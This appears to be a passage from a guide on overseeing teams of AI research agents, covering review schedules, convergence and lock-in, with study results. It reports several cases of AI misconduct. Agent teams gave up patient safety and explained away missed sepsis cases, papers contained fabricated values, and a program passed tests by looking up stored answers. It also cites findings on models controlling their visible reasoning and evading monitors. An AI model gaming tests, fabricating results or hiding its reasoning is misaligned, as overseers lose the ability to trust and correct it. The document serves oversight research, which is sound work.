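In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave the Mason and Watts task to groups of 16 language-model agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model from OpenAI. The groups used the same eight networks on 60 new maps, for a total of 480 games.

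Agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so each group learned about as much from the first round as a single agent would have. In another 480 games, the researchers added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first point at random, which raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points.

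| Searchers | Groups that came within one point of the top | Moves that landed close to a neighbour's last position | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, ordinary prompt | 25–54% | 77% | 0.25 |
| Agents, random first move | 62–76% | 86% | 0.42 |
| Standard statistical methods | 91–99% | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People in the original study | not comparable | 54% | 0.69 |

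The ranges in the second column cover three levels of map complexity, and those in the last two cover two statistical methods. The agents copied more than people did, but copying was much less closely related to their scores than to people's. By the last round, the agents were only two or three grid cells apart on average, compared with ten for people. They showed little of the imprecise copying that preserved variety in the human groups.

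With random first moves, the agents earned more in faster networks, as people had. But He and colleagues found no such advantage in the final round alone, and no sign that slow networks did better on the more complex maps.

This is limited evidence against Lazer and Friedman. Every map had one dominant peak, and the prompt asked the agents to maximise their total earnings, which rewards settling early. A research agent that can save its best solution has less reason to stop exploring. The finding about starting points is more useful, because the effect is large and an overseer can act on it with almost no effort. It also agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that giving agents different directions helps.

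### Learning from a common source

Agents that all consult the same source can become alike without seeing one another's work. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 researchers on NK landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5. The researchers could try a change, copy a neighbour in their network, or ask an AI system for advice on four of the 20 choices.

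One version of the AI offered everyone settings taken from the top performers. When a researcher asked the other version for help, it tested all 16 combinations of the four choices for that researcher and returned the best one. In a third community, only half of the researchers had access to this personalised version.

Shared advice made the researchers more alike and left them with poorer solutions in the long run. They improved quickly and then stalled when the AI replaced some of their copying, and did worst throughout when it replaced some of their own experiments. Personalised advice gave the best results at a low rate of use, but at a high rate the mixed community did better because the researchers without AI kept experimenting after the advice had stopped helping.

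That result comes partly from the simulation's design, in which the AI could only change the same four choices and asking for advice used up a turn even when the answer was useless. A research agent can consult a model and still run an experiment. The simulation supports keeping part of a team independent, but it does not establish one right rate of use, because frequent personalised advice was beneficial on a much more rugged landscape (K = 10).

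How agents use shared knowledge also matters. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms searching NK landscapes with 48 choices. Each firm made one change at a time until no single change helped, and only then learned from others. In one arrangement, it copied part of the design of the best firm it could see. In another, it compared the effects on its own design of up to ten partial practices from a catalogue of those common to several leading firms, and adopted the one that helped most.

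Over the second half of the 400 rounds, the share of firms with a design of their own fell from 98% to 84% under copying, and from 97.5% to 91.5% under the catalogue. The two arrangements had produced equally good solutions by round 200, so an overseer who compared them then would have seen no reason to prefer either. By round 400, firms using the catalogue had found better solutions.

Variety among the firms mattered more than whether their ideas came from the leading firms. Starting with nearly identical firms lowered the best solution's score by 0.0268, when good solutions reached about 0.74. Limiting firms to one catalogue practice at a time lowered it by 0.0091. Building the catalogue from random firms instead of the leaders lowered it by only 0.0021.

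Variety alone wasn't enough. When Almirall and Tucci forced every firm to adopt the most widely supported practice, the firms became more different as each repaired the misfit in its own way, but the best solution got worse. Their companion paper, *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), finds that copying from a shared pool of practices is no better than copying one peer unless each adopter checks whether a practice fits its own design.

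A practice can also stay popular after it has stopped working. Immediately after the simulation redrew the entire landscape, 93% of the catalogue's practices were still common among the leading firms, but choosing among ten of them was no better than taking one at random. Similarly, every agent may be using a setting only because it worked on the previous dataset.

In these simulations, firms pay to adopt practices but not to compare them. But a research agent has to run an experiment for each comparison. It can try ten borrowed changes in under an hour if each test takes five minutes, but it may be able to try only one or two if each run takes days.

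### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing work can also leave a gap in responsibility. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could be more effective than single agents but behave less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and tested remedies.

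In the main experiment, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how much safety to give up.

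With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

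Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders worked on their own modules and were less likely to run the complete program. When they did notice missed cases, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. The table shows how much each set-up improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that improvement disappears after controlling for whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

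| Set-up | Gain in share of cases caught | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (may be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The specification seems to have worked differently, since it did not lead agents to test more, but they made more cautious decisions within their own modules. Using both the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy on the two programming tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

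Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. In some teams, agents reviewed one another's code, sometimes with explicit instructions to consider safety. In others, every coder was told to report concerns to the manager or to take personal responsibility for the whole system, but making everyone responsible evidently does not ensure that anyone runs the test.

The explanation is less well supported than the remedy. A language model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Claude models, and each task was to build one product rather than to search for the best of many designs.

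Still, a research team could easily develop the same gap. One agent might prepare data, another write the training code and a third compare scores, each assuming that another had checked for test data in the training set. The contaminated experiments in Li's campaign show how much work such a fault can spoil, even with only two agents.

### Setting up a team

March gives a reason to value independent agents when only the best result counts. Separate projects may do worse on average than a coordinated effort, but their results vary more, so the best of them is more likely to be exceptional. If final scores follow a normal distribution, the best score from two independent agents averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. That average rises to 1.03 with four agents, 1.42 with eight, and 1.77 with sixteen.

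These gains shrink when the agents resemble one another. If the scores of eight agents have a correlation of ρ, the best is on average only

$$1.42\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

standard deviations above the mean. At ρ = 0.5 that is 1.01, slightly less than four independent agents would achieve. Sharing that raised the correlation from zero to 0.5 would have to improve the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations to break even. With a fixed budget, more agents also means a shorter run for each, so a small team with distinct starts is often a better buy than a large team of copies.

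An overseer can reasonably use copies of one model if she gives each a different, concrete starting design rather than relying on requests to be original. The random first move in the map experiment worked because the instruction set each agent's starting point, whereas a general request for a different approach had no effect in *Fork-and-Flush*. If the copies still arrive at the same design, a second model is worth trying. Neither He and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues mixed models within a team, so the benefit is uncertain, and models trained on much the same literature will share some habits.

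How often agents should see each other's results depends on the landscape. On a smooth problem, they can share everything immediately because they are all climbing the same hill. On a rugged problem, the overseer should keep designs private until each agent has had time to develop its own. For a loop like Karpathy's, the branch length worked out earlier, about 80 experiments, is a sensible minimum before the first exchange. A shared leaderboard that updates after every experiment exposes agents to each other's results too early, and it made Li's two agents converge.

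At each exchange, agents should receive parts of several good solutions and each test them independently, instead of all switching to the leader's solution. One or two agents can stay out of the exchange until the end, as March's slow learners. Reports of bugs and broken settings should go to everyone immediately, because an agent gains nothing from rediscovering them.

For safety, the overseer should write down what the complete system must and must not do, then assign one agent to test it as a whole. That agent needs time set aside for the tests and permission to change any part of the work except the scoring code and held-out data, which should stay locked for every agent. Running it on a different model might help it notice what the others miss, though nobody has tested this. The person who set up the team is still responsible for the result, so she should confirm that the testing agent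 ran the tests before the agents build on one another's work.

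## Placing human review during a run

A review gate is a point where the run waits for a person to approve, correct or redirect it. Every gate takes the overseer's time and usually the agent's too. It improves the run only if the overseer sees enough to make a better decision than the agent would have made alone, so what the agent shows her matters as much as how often it stops.

### What reaches the reviewer

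Rivkin and Siggelkow, in *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003), simulated firms in which managers review their subordinates' proposals. A firm on a rugged landscape has to search widely for a good combination of choices and then stick with it. Review mainly helps the firm stick with its choices, because it stops one department from making a change that spoils another's work. But review can also make the firm settle too early, and in some conditions a reviewing hierarchy lowered long-run performance. Rivkin and Siggelkow also questioned the belief that capable subordinates make review less valuable, since capable subordinates widen the search, and a wider search tends to make a stabilizing influence more valuable.

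Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006) showed in *When exploration backfires* that more exploration by subordinates can leave the whole firm exploring less. A department head who looks at only a few options will sometimes send up one that is poor for the department but good for the firm. With many options to choose from, the head will nearly always find one the department prefers and send that up instead, so the manager above never hears about the rest. This hurts the firm when choices in one department affect results in another and the firm needs a broad search.

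The three-choice training script shows how this could happen with an agent. Suppose the agent starts at 000, tests one or more of the three single changes, and reports only the one that scores highest. The overseer knows that the new optimizer needs a longer warm-up, so she would approve the warm-up if she saw it. If the agent tests one change at random, she sees the warm-up one time in three. If it tests two, the chance is still one in three, because the warm-up scores higher than the new optimizer but lower than the larger batch. If it tests all three, it always reports the larger batch, so she never sees the warm-up.

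The agent can leave out an option the overseer would want, even though it has no department to protect, because it ranks options by the in-loop metric and she cares about where they lead. *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes an industrial computing company whose executives set off a burst of innovation by restricting how much their subordinates explored. An overseer has an easier remedy because an agent can simply forward its whole list of results, and in this case even the top two would have included the warm-up.

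### Seven schedules compared

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most direct test so far of where people should step in. Its system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from literature search to finished paper. The team tried it on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input, scored the papers from 1 to 10, and accepted those that scored at least 5.

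| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | The Gate-Only stages plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
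| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. Their acceptance rates, such as 87.5% for CoPilot, exclude runs that produced no valid paper. The last column of the table shows acceptance rates over all ten topics, where CoPilot's rate is 70%. If failed runs count as zero, average quality is 5.8 for CoPilot, 5.2 for Step-by-Step and 3.2 for Full-Auto, which removes most of CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step.

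The sample of ten topics is also very small. If the schedules made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least as wide as 7 against 2 would occur about 7% of the time, and a gap at least as wide as 7 against 5 about 65% of the time. The results are therefore fair evidence that targeted input works better than no input, but hardly any evidence that it works better than approving everything.

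It isn't clear how much input CoPilot needed. The results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot also let the system pause when it was uncertain, and those pauses may account for some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues wrote the expert input in advance and delivered it by script instead of using live reviewers, so the experiment did not test what happens when reviewers are tired, busy or wrong. Each schedule was supposed to get the same scripted input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have received everything CoPilot did, plus approvals at the other 17 stages. Liu and colleagues think these approvals added noise, but it is hard to see how a bare approval could lower a paper's score by two points.

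They also don't say who graded the papers. For the one topic they describe in detail, the scores come from the system's own quality check at stage 20, which is also one of the six stages where CoPilot received input. If that check graded every paper, some of the input may have raised the score without improving the research.

The benefit was smaller in a separate test with stricter grading. On 25 topics, two AI reviewers independently examined the code, outputs and write-up. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for Full-Auto, and most of the difference came from better analysis of the results.

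The comparison is more useful as evidence about timing. On one topic, early guidance cut a planned experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the budget could cover. Guidance that came only after the experiments helped keep claims in line with the evidence, but it couldn't supply missing results, and four of those ten runs ended without a valid paper.

Another topic was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will do on new data. The unattended system wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had the same result, zero. An automatic check had flagged the identical results, but the run went on. The numbers then passed verification because the system had recorded them. In the CoPilot run, the scripted expert asked the system to make sure that the methods gave different results, and they did. An overseer could check for the same thing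 in a small pilot before the agent uses its main budget.

### What a pause costs

Suppose each experiment takes five minutes, each review takes 15, and the agent is idle during reviews. Without reviews, the agent completes 12 experiments an hour. If a person reviews every experiment, the agent completes three an hour, a cut of 75%. A review after every 25 experiments adds 15 minutes to 125 minutes of work and cuts output by about 11%.

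Waiting longer between reviews reduces idle time but increases the work wasted after a mistake. A short calculation gives the best interval, though it is an inference, not an established rule for research agents. Let T be the running time between reviews, L the delay each review causes, and λ the rate at which the run derails. A run derails when something, such as a bug in the data or a drift away from the question, makes further work worthless until somebody corrects it.

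Every minute of running costs L/T minutes of waiting. A derailment starts, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it wastes about T/2 minutes. The total loss per minute of running is therefore

$$C(T)=\frac{L}{T}+\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The loss is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\lambda}}$$

If a review takes 15 minutes and a run derails once per 1,000 minutes, the best interval between reviews is about 173 minutes, or 35 experiments. At that interval, waiting and derailments together lose about 17 minutes for every 100 minutes of running. The loss changes slowly near this interval, rising to about 18 minutes with a review every 25 experiments and 22 with one every 70, but it reaches about 33 with one every ten.

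An overseer will seldom know λ very well, but if her guess is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total loss rises by only a quarter. She can estimate λ from earlier runs. If three of her last 20 reviews, each after 125 minutes of work, found the run off course, that is three derailments in 2,500 minutes, and the interval should be about 158 minutes.

The delay L includes the time before anyone starts reading. If the overseer takes two hours to respond, the best interval rises to about 490 minutes, or 98 experiments. The calculation becomes rough at that length, because it assumes that two derailments rarely fall between the same two reviews.

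The reviewer can avoid most of the idle time by letting the agent continue in a separate branch while she reads. L then stands for the value of her time, measured in minutes of agent work. An hour of an expert's attention may well be worth more than an hour on one graphics processor, so constant review isn't necessarily worthwhile even when the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

When experiments are long, the overseer can review every result. The median substantial training run in Safdar and Saadeldin's vision-transformer study took about two and a half hours. A 15-minute review after each such run would cut output by only 9%, and the 173-minute review interval is close to the length of a single run.

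The formula also assumes that the reviewer always catches the problem. If she notices only half of all derailments, each one lasts one extra interval on average, the best interval drops to 100 minutes, and the loss rises from 17 minutes per 100 to 30. If she took twice as long per review but caught every derailment, the loss would be about 24 minutes. An overseer who keeps missing problems should therefore consider making reviews slower and more careful before making them more frequent.

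The same delay slows a good agent proportionally more than a poor one. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents searching NK landscapes with 100 choices. One agent chose the best available experiment 90% of the time. Another did so 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The stronger agent finished 8.6 times as fast when tests were quick and needed no authorisation, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the choices required slow authorisation. The stronger agent wasted little time elsewhere, so the delay made up a larger share of its total time.

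Luuk sees this as an argument for such delays, because they hold back a dangerous agent the most. The formula has no term for danger. It includes only wasted minutes, on the assumption that the next review can fix any problem. If an agent could delete the only copy of some data, release a model, contact people outside the project or run hazardous equipment, a person should approve the action beforehand, however long the wait.

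### Where to put the gates

Gates at fixed stages, like the three in the Gate-Only schedule, are the simplest to set up, and reviewers can prepare because they know in advance when they will be needed. But a fixed gate can fall when there is nothing to decide, or long after the important decision has been made.

Other systems pause for human review when the research might change direction. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis. The system works alone within a round. Between rounds it proposes hypotheses, and a scientist chooses one, edits it or writes another. On a task of predicting the effects of protein mutations, the version steered by an expert beat an autonomous run and ranked below only one of 106 existing methods. On another task, classifying variable stars, the system without any steering had the best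 score of those compared.

The results fit the idea that people should choose the direction and agents should do the work, but the steered and autonomous runs could have differed by chance. People also step in only at the end of a round, so if the agent makes a mistake partway through, nobody corrects it until it has finished testing that hypothesis.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, recorded every human intervention in a project on copper–zinc catalysts. Over about two weeks, their agents made 13,679 tool calls (requests to run code, search files and so on) and revised the plan six times. People intervened 16 times:

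| Intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Set the initial specification | 1 |
| Corrected a local technical problem | 3 |
| Imposed a constraint on the method | 1 |
| Changed the goal | 2 |
| Approved a choice of direction or resolved a problem the system had escalated | 9 |

The team turned each technical correction into a written procedure for the agents, and none of the corrected problems came back. The remaining interventions were mostly about strategy, as they were in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week record.

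An AI auditor checked the work between these human decisions. A draft paper claimed that the shape of the metal surface reversed the effect of formate, a molecule that sticks to it. The auditor noticed that the two surfaces also differed in how much formate covered them. New calculations with the same coverage on both surfaces overturned the claim. This is one project with no comparison run, so nobody can tell whether 16 interventions were too many, too few or in the wrong places.

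A system can also pause a run when it is uncertain how to proceed. The one described in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) pauses under conditions including contradictory findings, an ambiguous request, incompatible next steps, evidence that supports several conclusions, and a large analysis that the user never asked for. It also pauses when more work seems unlikely to add much. These are sensible moments to ask for help, but Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the system's data analysis, not its pauses.

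AutoResearchClaw has a similar feature called SmartPause, which stops more often at stages where the researcher has overruled the system before and less often where she usually approves. Liu and colleagues did not test it separately. SmartPause could work badly with a careless reviewer, because each approval she gives without reading makes the system less likely to stop for her review next time.

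The main problem with pausing for review when an agent is uncertain is that the agent can be confidently wrong. The agents that Tan, Zhou and colleagues studied declared they had reached a limit and later beat it. A pause triggered by uncertainty would miss a mistake like that, so an overseer who uses such pauses should also set a maximum time between reviews.

Some sequences should run to the end before anyone reviews them. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) had an agent operate an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample by blasting material off its surface, which destroys the spot being measured. The agent stopped after every measurement to judge the data. But they note that if a series tracks how atoms spread through a heated sample over time, the spacing of the measurements is part of the experiment. Pausing to inspect the third measurement would delay the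 fourth and spoil it, so the review should come at the end of the series.

A research loop also has sequences that should normally run without interruption. If the overseer has committed to a fixed number of attempts at a research direction, she should let them finish before intervening. She should also avoid interrupting a comparison between two scripts when only one has finished its runs. She should still be able to stop the attempts or the comparison for safety.

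Ievlev and colleagues also controlled irreversible steps without a researcher sitting beside the machine. A researcher reviewed the plan twice before the run, once to check that it would answer the scientific question and once to check that the instrument could carry it out safely. The agent drafted the safety limits, the researcher approved them, and separate software enforced them. During the run, the agent could accept a measurement, correct a setting using an agreed rule, retry once at a spare location, or stop and call the researcher. It made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours and needed less than two hours of her attention.

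Rules work for actions whose risks people can describe beforehand. A limit on beam current, for example, is easy to write down and enforce. A rule for whether a model is safe to release is much harder to write, so the agent should wait for a person to decide.

### How people spend their attention

*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight chip-design projects in which one faculty member and seven students gave agents difficult questions about design software, several of them outside the group's expertise. The group decided what would count as success and let the agents choose the method. The supervising researcher later estimated that this took only a few active hours a week.

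People often intervened to stop agents from drifting. In one project, agents kept trying to restrict a problem until it was easy enough to prove something about, and people had to insist on the original question. In others, audits and documentation crowded out the research. Of 16 interventions that Zhu and colleagues selected from a project on logic circuits, four cut back unnecessary procedure. Because the team chose which episodes to count, this doesn't show what supervisors did most of the time, but it is a reason to be careful about adding checks, since an agent that has to satisfy too many may spend its time on paperwork.

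People also suggested technical ideas. Evaluating several circuit changes as a batch led to a useful speed-up, but adding feedback about electrical resistance and capacitance did not improve the design. The agent should test a reviewer's idea like any other hypothesis.

The most useful checks changed what the agents did next. In a project on routing wires, a counterexample disproved a proposed guarantee, and the agents found a sound construction 53 minutes later. In another project, a program passed hundreds of tests by looking up stored solutions to the test inputs. The circuits it returned were correct, so more tests of the same kind would have passed too. Testing it on inputs that weren't stored revealed the lookup. A new check probably isn't worth the interruption if the overseer wouldn't do anything differently when it failed.

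Scientists seem to want review to check more than whether the result is correct. Ai2, an AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Their concerns covered validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. They wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method, and which files it had opened, none of which a reviewer could learn from the final score.

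Some also worried about their own expertise. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI to learn skills they would later teach. This matters for review gates because a person who never does the work may lose the ability to judge it. The scientists were a small group drawn from participants in earlier surveys, and interviews about what they want can't show which kind of review works best.

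### When the agent misleads its reviewer

A serious objection to relying on review gates is that the agent may mislead the reviewer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. A reviewer who reads a clear, sensible chain of thought can therefore be less confident than before that it includes the considerations that shaped the agent's decisions.

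An agent can mislead reviewers without intending to. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of AutoResearchClaw that checks reported numbers against recorded results, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. A reviewer who read only the finished text would probably have preferred the papers produced without the check.

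An overseer should review the agent's work directly and use its summary as a guide to where to look. She needs the code, the edits, the raw outputs and a log of every run, including the abandoned ones. Software outside the agent's control should write the log. For a five-minute experiment, she can simply rerun the winning script from a clean copy.

The reviewer should also choose some of the records herself, though random checks often miss false entries when they are rare. If 5% of the entries in a long log are false, a random check of ten will find at least one only 40% of the time, and she would need to check 45 for a 90% chance. It makes sense to start with the results her next decision depends on, then sample from the rest.

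Another agent can do much of the reading. Queen and colleagues save every step of a DiscoveryAgent project and let an audit agent trace claims, rerun analyses and answer a scientist's questions about them. In a study, human reviewers with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed manually. On a real project, audit agents found that the system had used test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, fixed the problem and repeated the work.

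These results are encouraging for ordinary mistakes. But the controlled tests used errors that researchers had inserted, not errors a capable agent was trying to hide, and an auditor built on the same model may share the agent's blind spots. Records of actions have limits too. In the UK institute's tests, models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes evaded the monitor more often when it saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

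The overseer still has good reason to read both the agent's reasoning and the record, since a contradiction between them is worth investigating. If they agree, she has some evidence, but not enough to trust the agent with a dangerous action. Restricting the agent's permissions is safer for such actions, because the restrictions hold even if the agent has fooled her.

### A schedule for one run

The following schedule is for a fast loop like Karpathy's. It is an inference from the calculation and the cases above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

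| Point in the run | Does the agent wait? | What the overseer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Yes | The plan, scoring code, permissions and safety limits |
| After a small pilot | Yes | Whether conditions that should differ give different results |
| About every 35 experiments | No, if it can continue in a branch | The full list of attempts, the edits and a rerun of the best script |
| At a proposed change of direction | Yes | The case for changing, and the options the agent ranked lower |
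| During an agreed sequence of attempts | No, except for a safety stop | The whole sequence, once it ends |
| Before an irreversible or dangerous action | Always | The exact action, and evidence from outside the agent's own account |

If a regular review falls inside an agreed sequence, the reviewer can postpone it until the end. If the sequence is very long, a quick check for broken code or contaminated data does no harm, as long as she doesn't judge the idea by its early scores.

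A review schedule that works for one agent may be impossible with several. If each agent works for 173 minutes and then waits for a 15-minute review, reviewing four agents takes about a third of the overseer's time. Reviewing twelve takes nearly all of it, not counting the time she needs to handle changes of direction. At that point she needs fewer agents, shorter reviews, or an audit agent to decide which runs she should review first.

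The reviewer can adjust the interval between reviews during the run. Ten clean reviews, 173 minutes apart, cover 1,730 minutes. If she cautiously assumes that the next derailment is about to happen, the estimated rate is one per 1,730 minutes, and the interval rises to about 228 minutes. Before lengthening it, though, she should check whether the reviews were clean because the work was sound or because she missed something. A colleague can plant a few harmless faults in a copy of the log, and the share she finds gives a rough estimate of how reliable her reviews are.

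## Recognising premature convergence and lock-in

A flat score curve can have three causes. The agent may have reached the best solution. It may have narrowed its search to one kind of solution before trying better kinds, which is premature convergence. Finally, the agent or overseer may know of a better direction but stay with the present one because past investment has made it hard to switch, which is lock-in.

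All three can happen in the three-choice training script. An agent at 111 stops improving because 0.83 is the best possible score. An agent at 010 stops improving if it keeps adjusting the batch size and never tries the new optimizer together with the longer warm-up. Another agent at 010 may have read that this pair works well, but the code it has built up over forty experiments runs only with the old optimizer. The score curve looks the same in all three cases. A plateau is weak evidence that an agent has finished, since the independent runs in *Fork-and-Flush* levelled off at very different scores.

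### How a direction becomes hard to leave

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur explained how a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. People adopt technology A or B one after another, in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose a personal preference is worth five units and each earlier adoption adds one. Once A leads by more than five adoptions, even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Chance determines which technology gains this lead, and it may be the one that would be worse if both had the same number of users.

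Reversing the outcome also takes a larger subsidy as A's lead grows. Someone who prefers B will choose it for a subsidy of just over one unit when A leads by six, but the subsidy has to exceed 45 units when A leads by fifty.

In a research loop, experiments take the place of adopters. Each one leaves behind code, tools and settings that make the next experiment in the same direction more productive, so a lucky early gain can determine where the whole budget goes. An overseer is better placed than Arthur's adopters because she controls the entire budget and can choose to spend some of it on building up B. None of the adopters had a reason to do that for everyone else at their own expense.

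In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described a related problem, the competency trap. As in March's 1991 paper, an organization becomes so practised at an inferior procedure that a better one looks worse. In Arthur's model, by contrast, people can know that one option would have been better for everyone and still have good reason to choose another.

After 100 experiments, an agent's tuned settings fit its present architecture closely, which creates a competency trap. The overseer can give a rival architecture 20 tuning experiments of its own and compare its score with the score the present architecture had reached after its first 20.

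Accumulated code is closer to Arthur's lock-in, because replacing it takes real work. Suppose a run is limited to 300 experiments. Switching direction takes as long as 30 experiments for tuning, plus one more for every ten already run, because the agent has to rewrite the code from those experiments. After t experiments, the switch takes as long as 30 + 0.1t experiments and the agent has 300 − t left, so it can complete the switch only if it starts by experiment 245. After that, the agent is right to stay with the inferior direction, and the mistake was not looking for a better one earlier.

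A reviewer's approvals make a direction harder to drop, an effect that logs don't record. If she has approved a direction at three review gates, dropping it means admitting that those approvals were mistaken. An agent that reads the approvals may also treat them as an instruction to continue. It would probably help to have each approval expire after a set number of experiments, such as 40, and to have a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier approvals decide whether to renew it. Nobody has tested this with research agents.

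### Different edits, one idea

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how variety runs out in loops like Karpathy's. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, edited code for four tasks and kept each edit that improved the in-loop metric. Every ten iterations, the researchers also evaluated the best version so far on an audit metric, which tested the same general ability on different data and was hidden from the agent.

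| What the agent edited | In-loop metric | Audit metric | In-loop gain divided by audited gain, iteration 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a small language model | Loss on similar text | Prediction of two other collections of text | 2.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Win rate on 500 prompts | General knowledge and following instructions | 2.2 |
| Training on school mathematics | Accuracy on similar problems | Science questions and harder mathematics | 2.6 |
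| A program that writes prompts | Accuracy on easy science questions | Harder science and common-sense questions | 2.0 |

He and colleagues tracked variety in four ways:

- Surface diversity is the average difference in wording between the code changes in the last 20 accepted edits.
- The cluster count starts from a one-sentence description of what each edit is for. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and the measure counts the groups that are still gaining members.
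- Mechanism entropy shows how evenly the last 20 accepted edits spread over nine categories, such as optimizer, architecture and data.
- Corpus similarity compares each description with the closest of 1.1 million abstracts of machine-learning and language-processing papers.

Over 500 iterations, surface diversity hardly changed, while the number of clusters fell by 50 to 70%. On the instruction-tuning task, entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between iterations 30 and 300, and the gap between in-loop and audited gains more than tripled. Descriptions also became more similar to published abstracts, which is consistent with an agent falling back on familiar ideas. However, this similarity agreed only moderately with people's novelty ratings, so it is the weakest of the four measures.

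On the language-model task, 74% of the edits accepted by iteration 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. Late in one run, the agent lengthened the warm-up from 200 steps to 240, then shortened it to 220. These edits belonged to one small family of ideas, but they touched different lines of code, so an overseer skimming the changes would probably have seen nothing wrong.

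He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to three effects that reinforce one another. The model initially proposes common kinds of edit more often, the acceptance rule favours edits with small but reliable gains, and the agent then imitates the accepted edits in its history. Suppose an agent proposes schedule and architecture edits equally often, and the loop accepts 10% of the schedule edits and 5% of the architecture edits. Accepted schedule edits then outnumber accepted architecture edits by two to one. If each round of proposals copies the ratio of the previous round's accepted edits, that ratio rises to four to one, then eight to one. This happens regardless of which kind of edit could eventually bring the larger improvement.

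An agent close to a good peak should be making small refinements, so narrowing isn't always a fault. The growing gap between in-loop and audit scores is stronger evidence of one. Ten points on one test may not be equivalent to ten on another, so He and colleagues checked their comparison with edits whose worth they already knew. Twelve published improvements kept 93% of their in-loop gain on the audit metrics, while eight edits designed to exploit the in-loop test kept 11%.

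Another search picked edits at random from 200 that the model had written at the start. Its in-loop gain was only about half that of the ordinary loop, but multiplying out the figures gives an audited gain of 81% to 98% of the ordinary loop's, depending on the task. Much of the agent's gain from adapting to its results therefore came from fitting the in-loop metric more closely.

### The remedy and its parts

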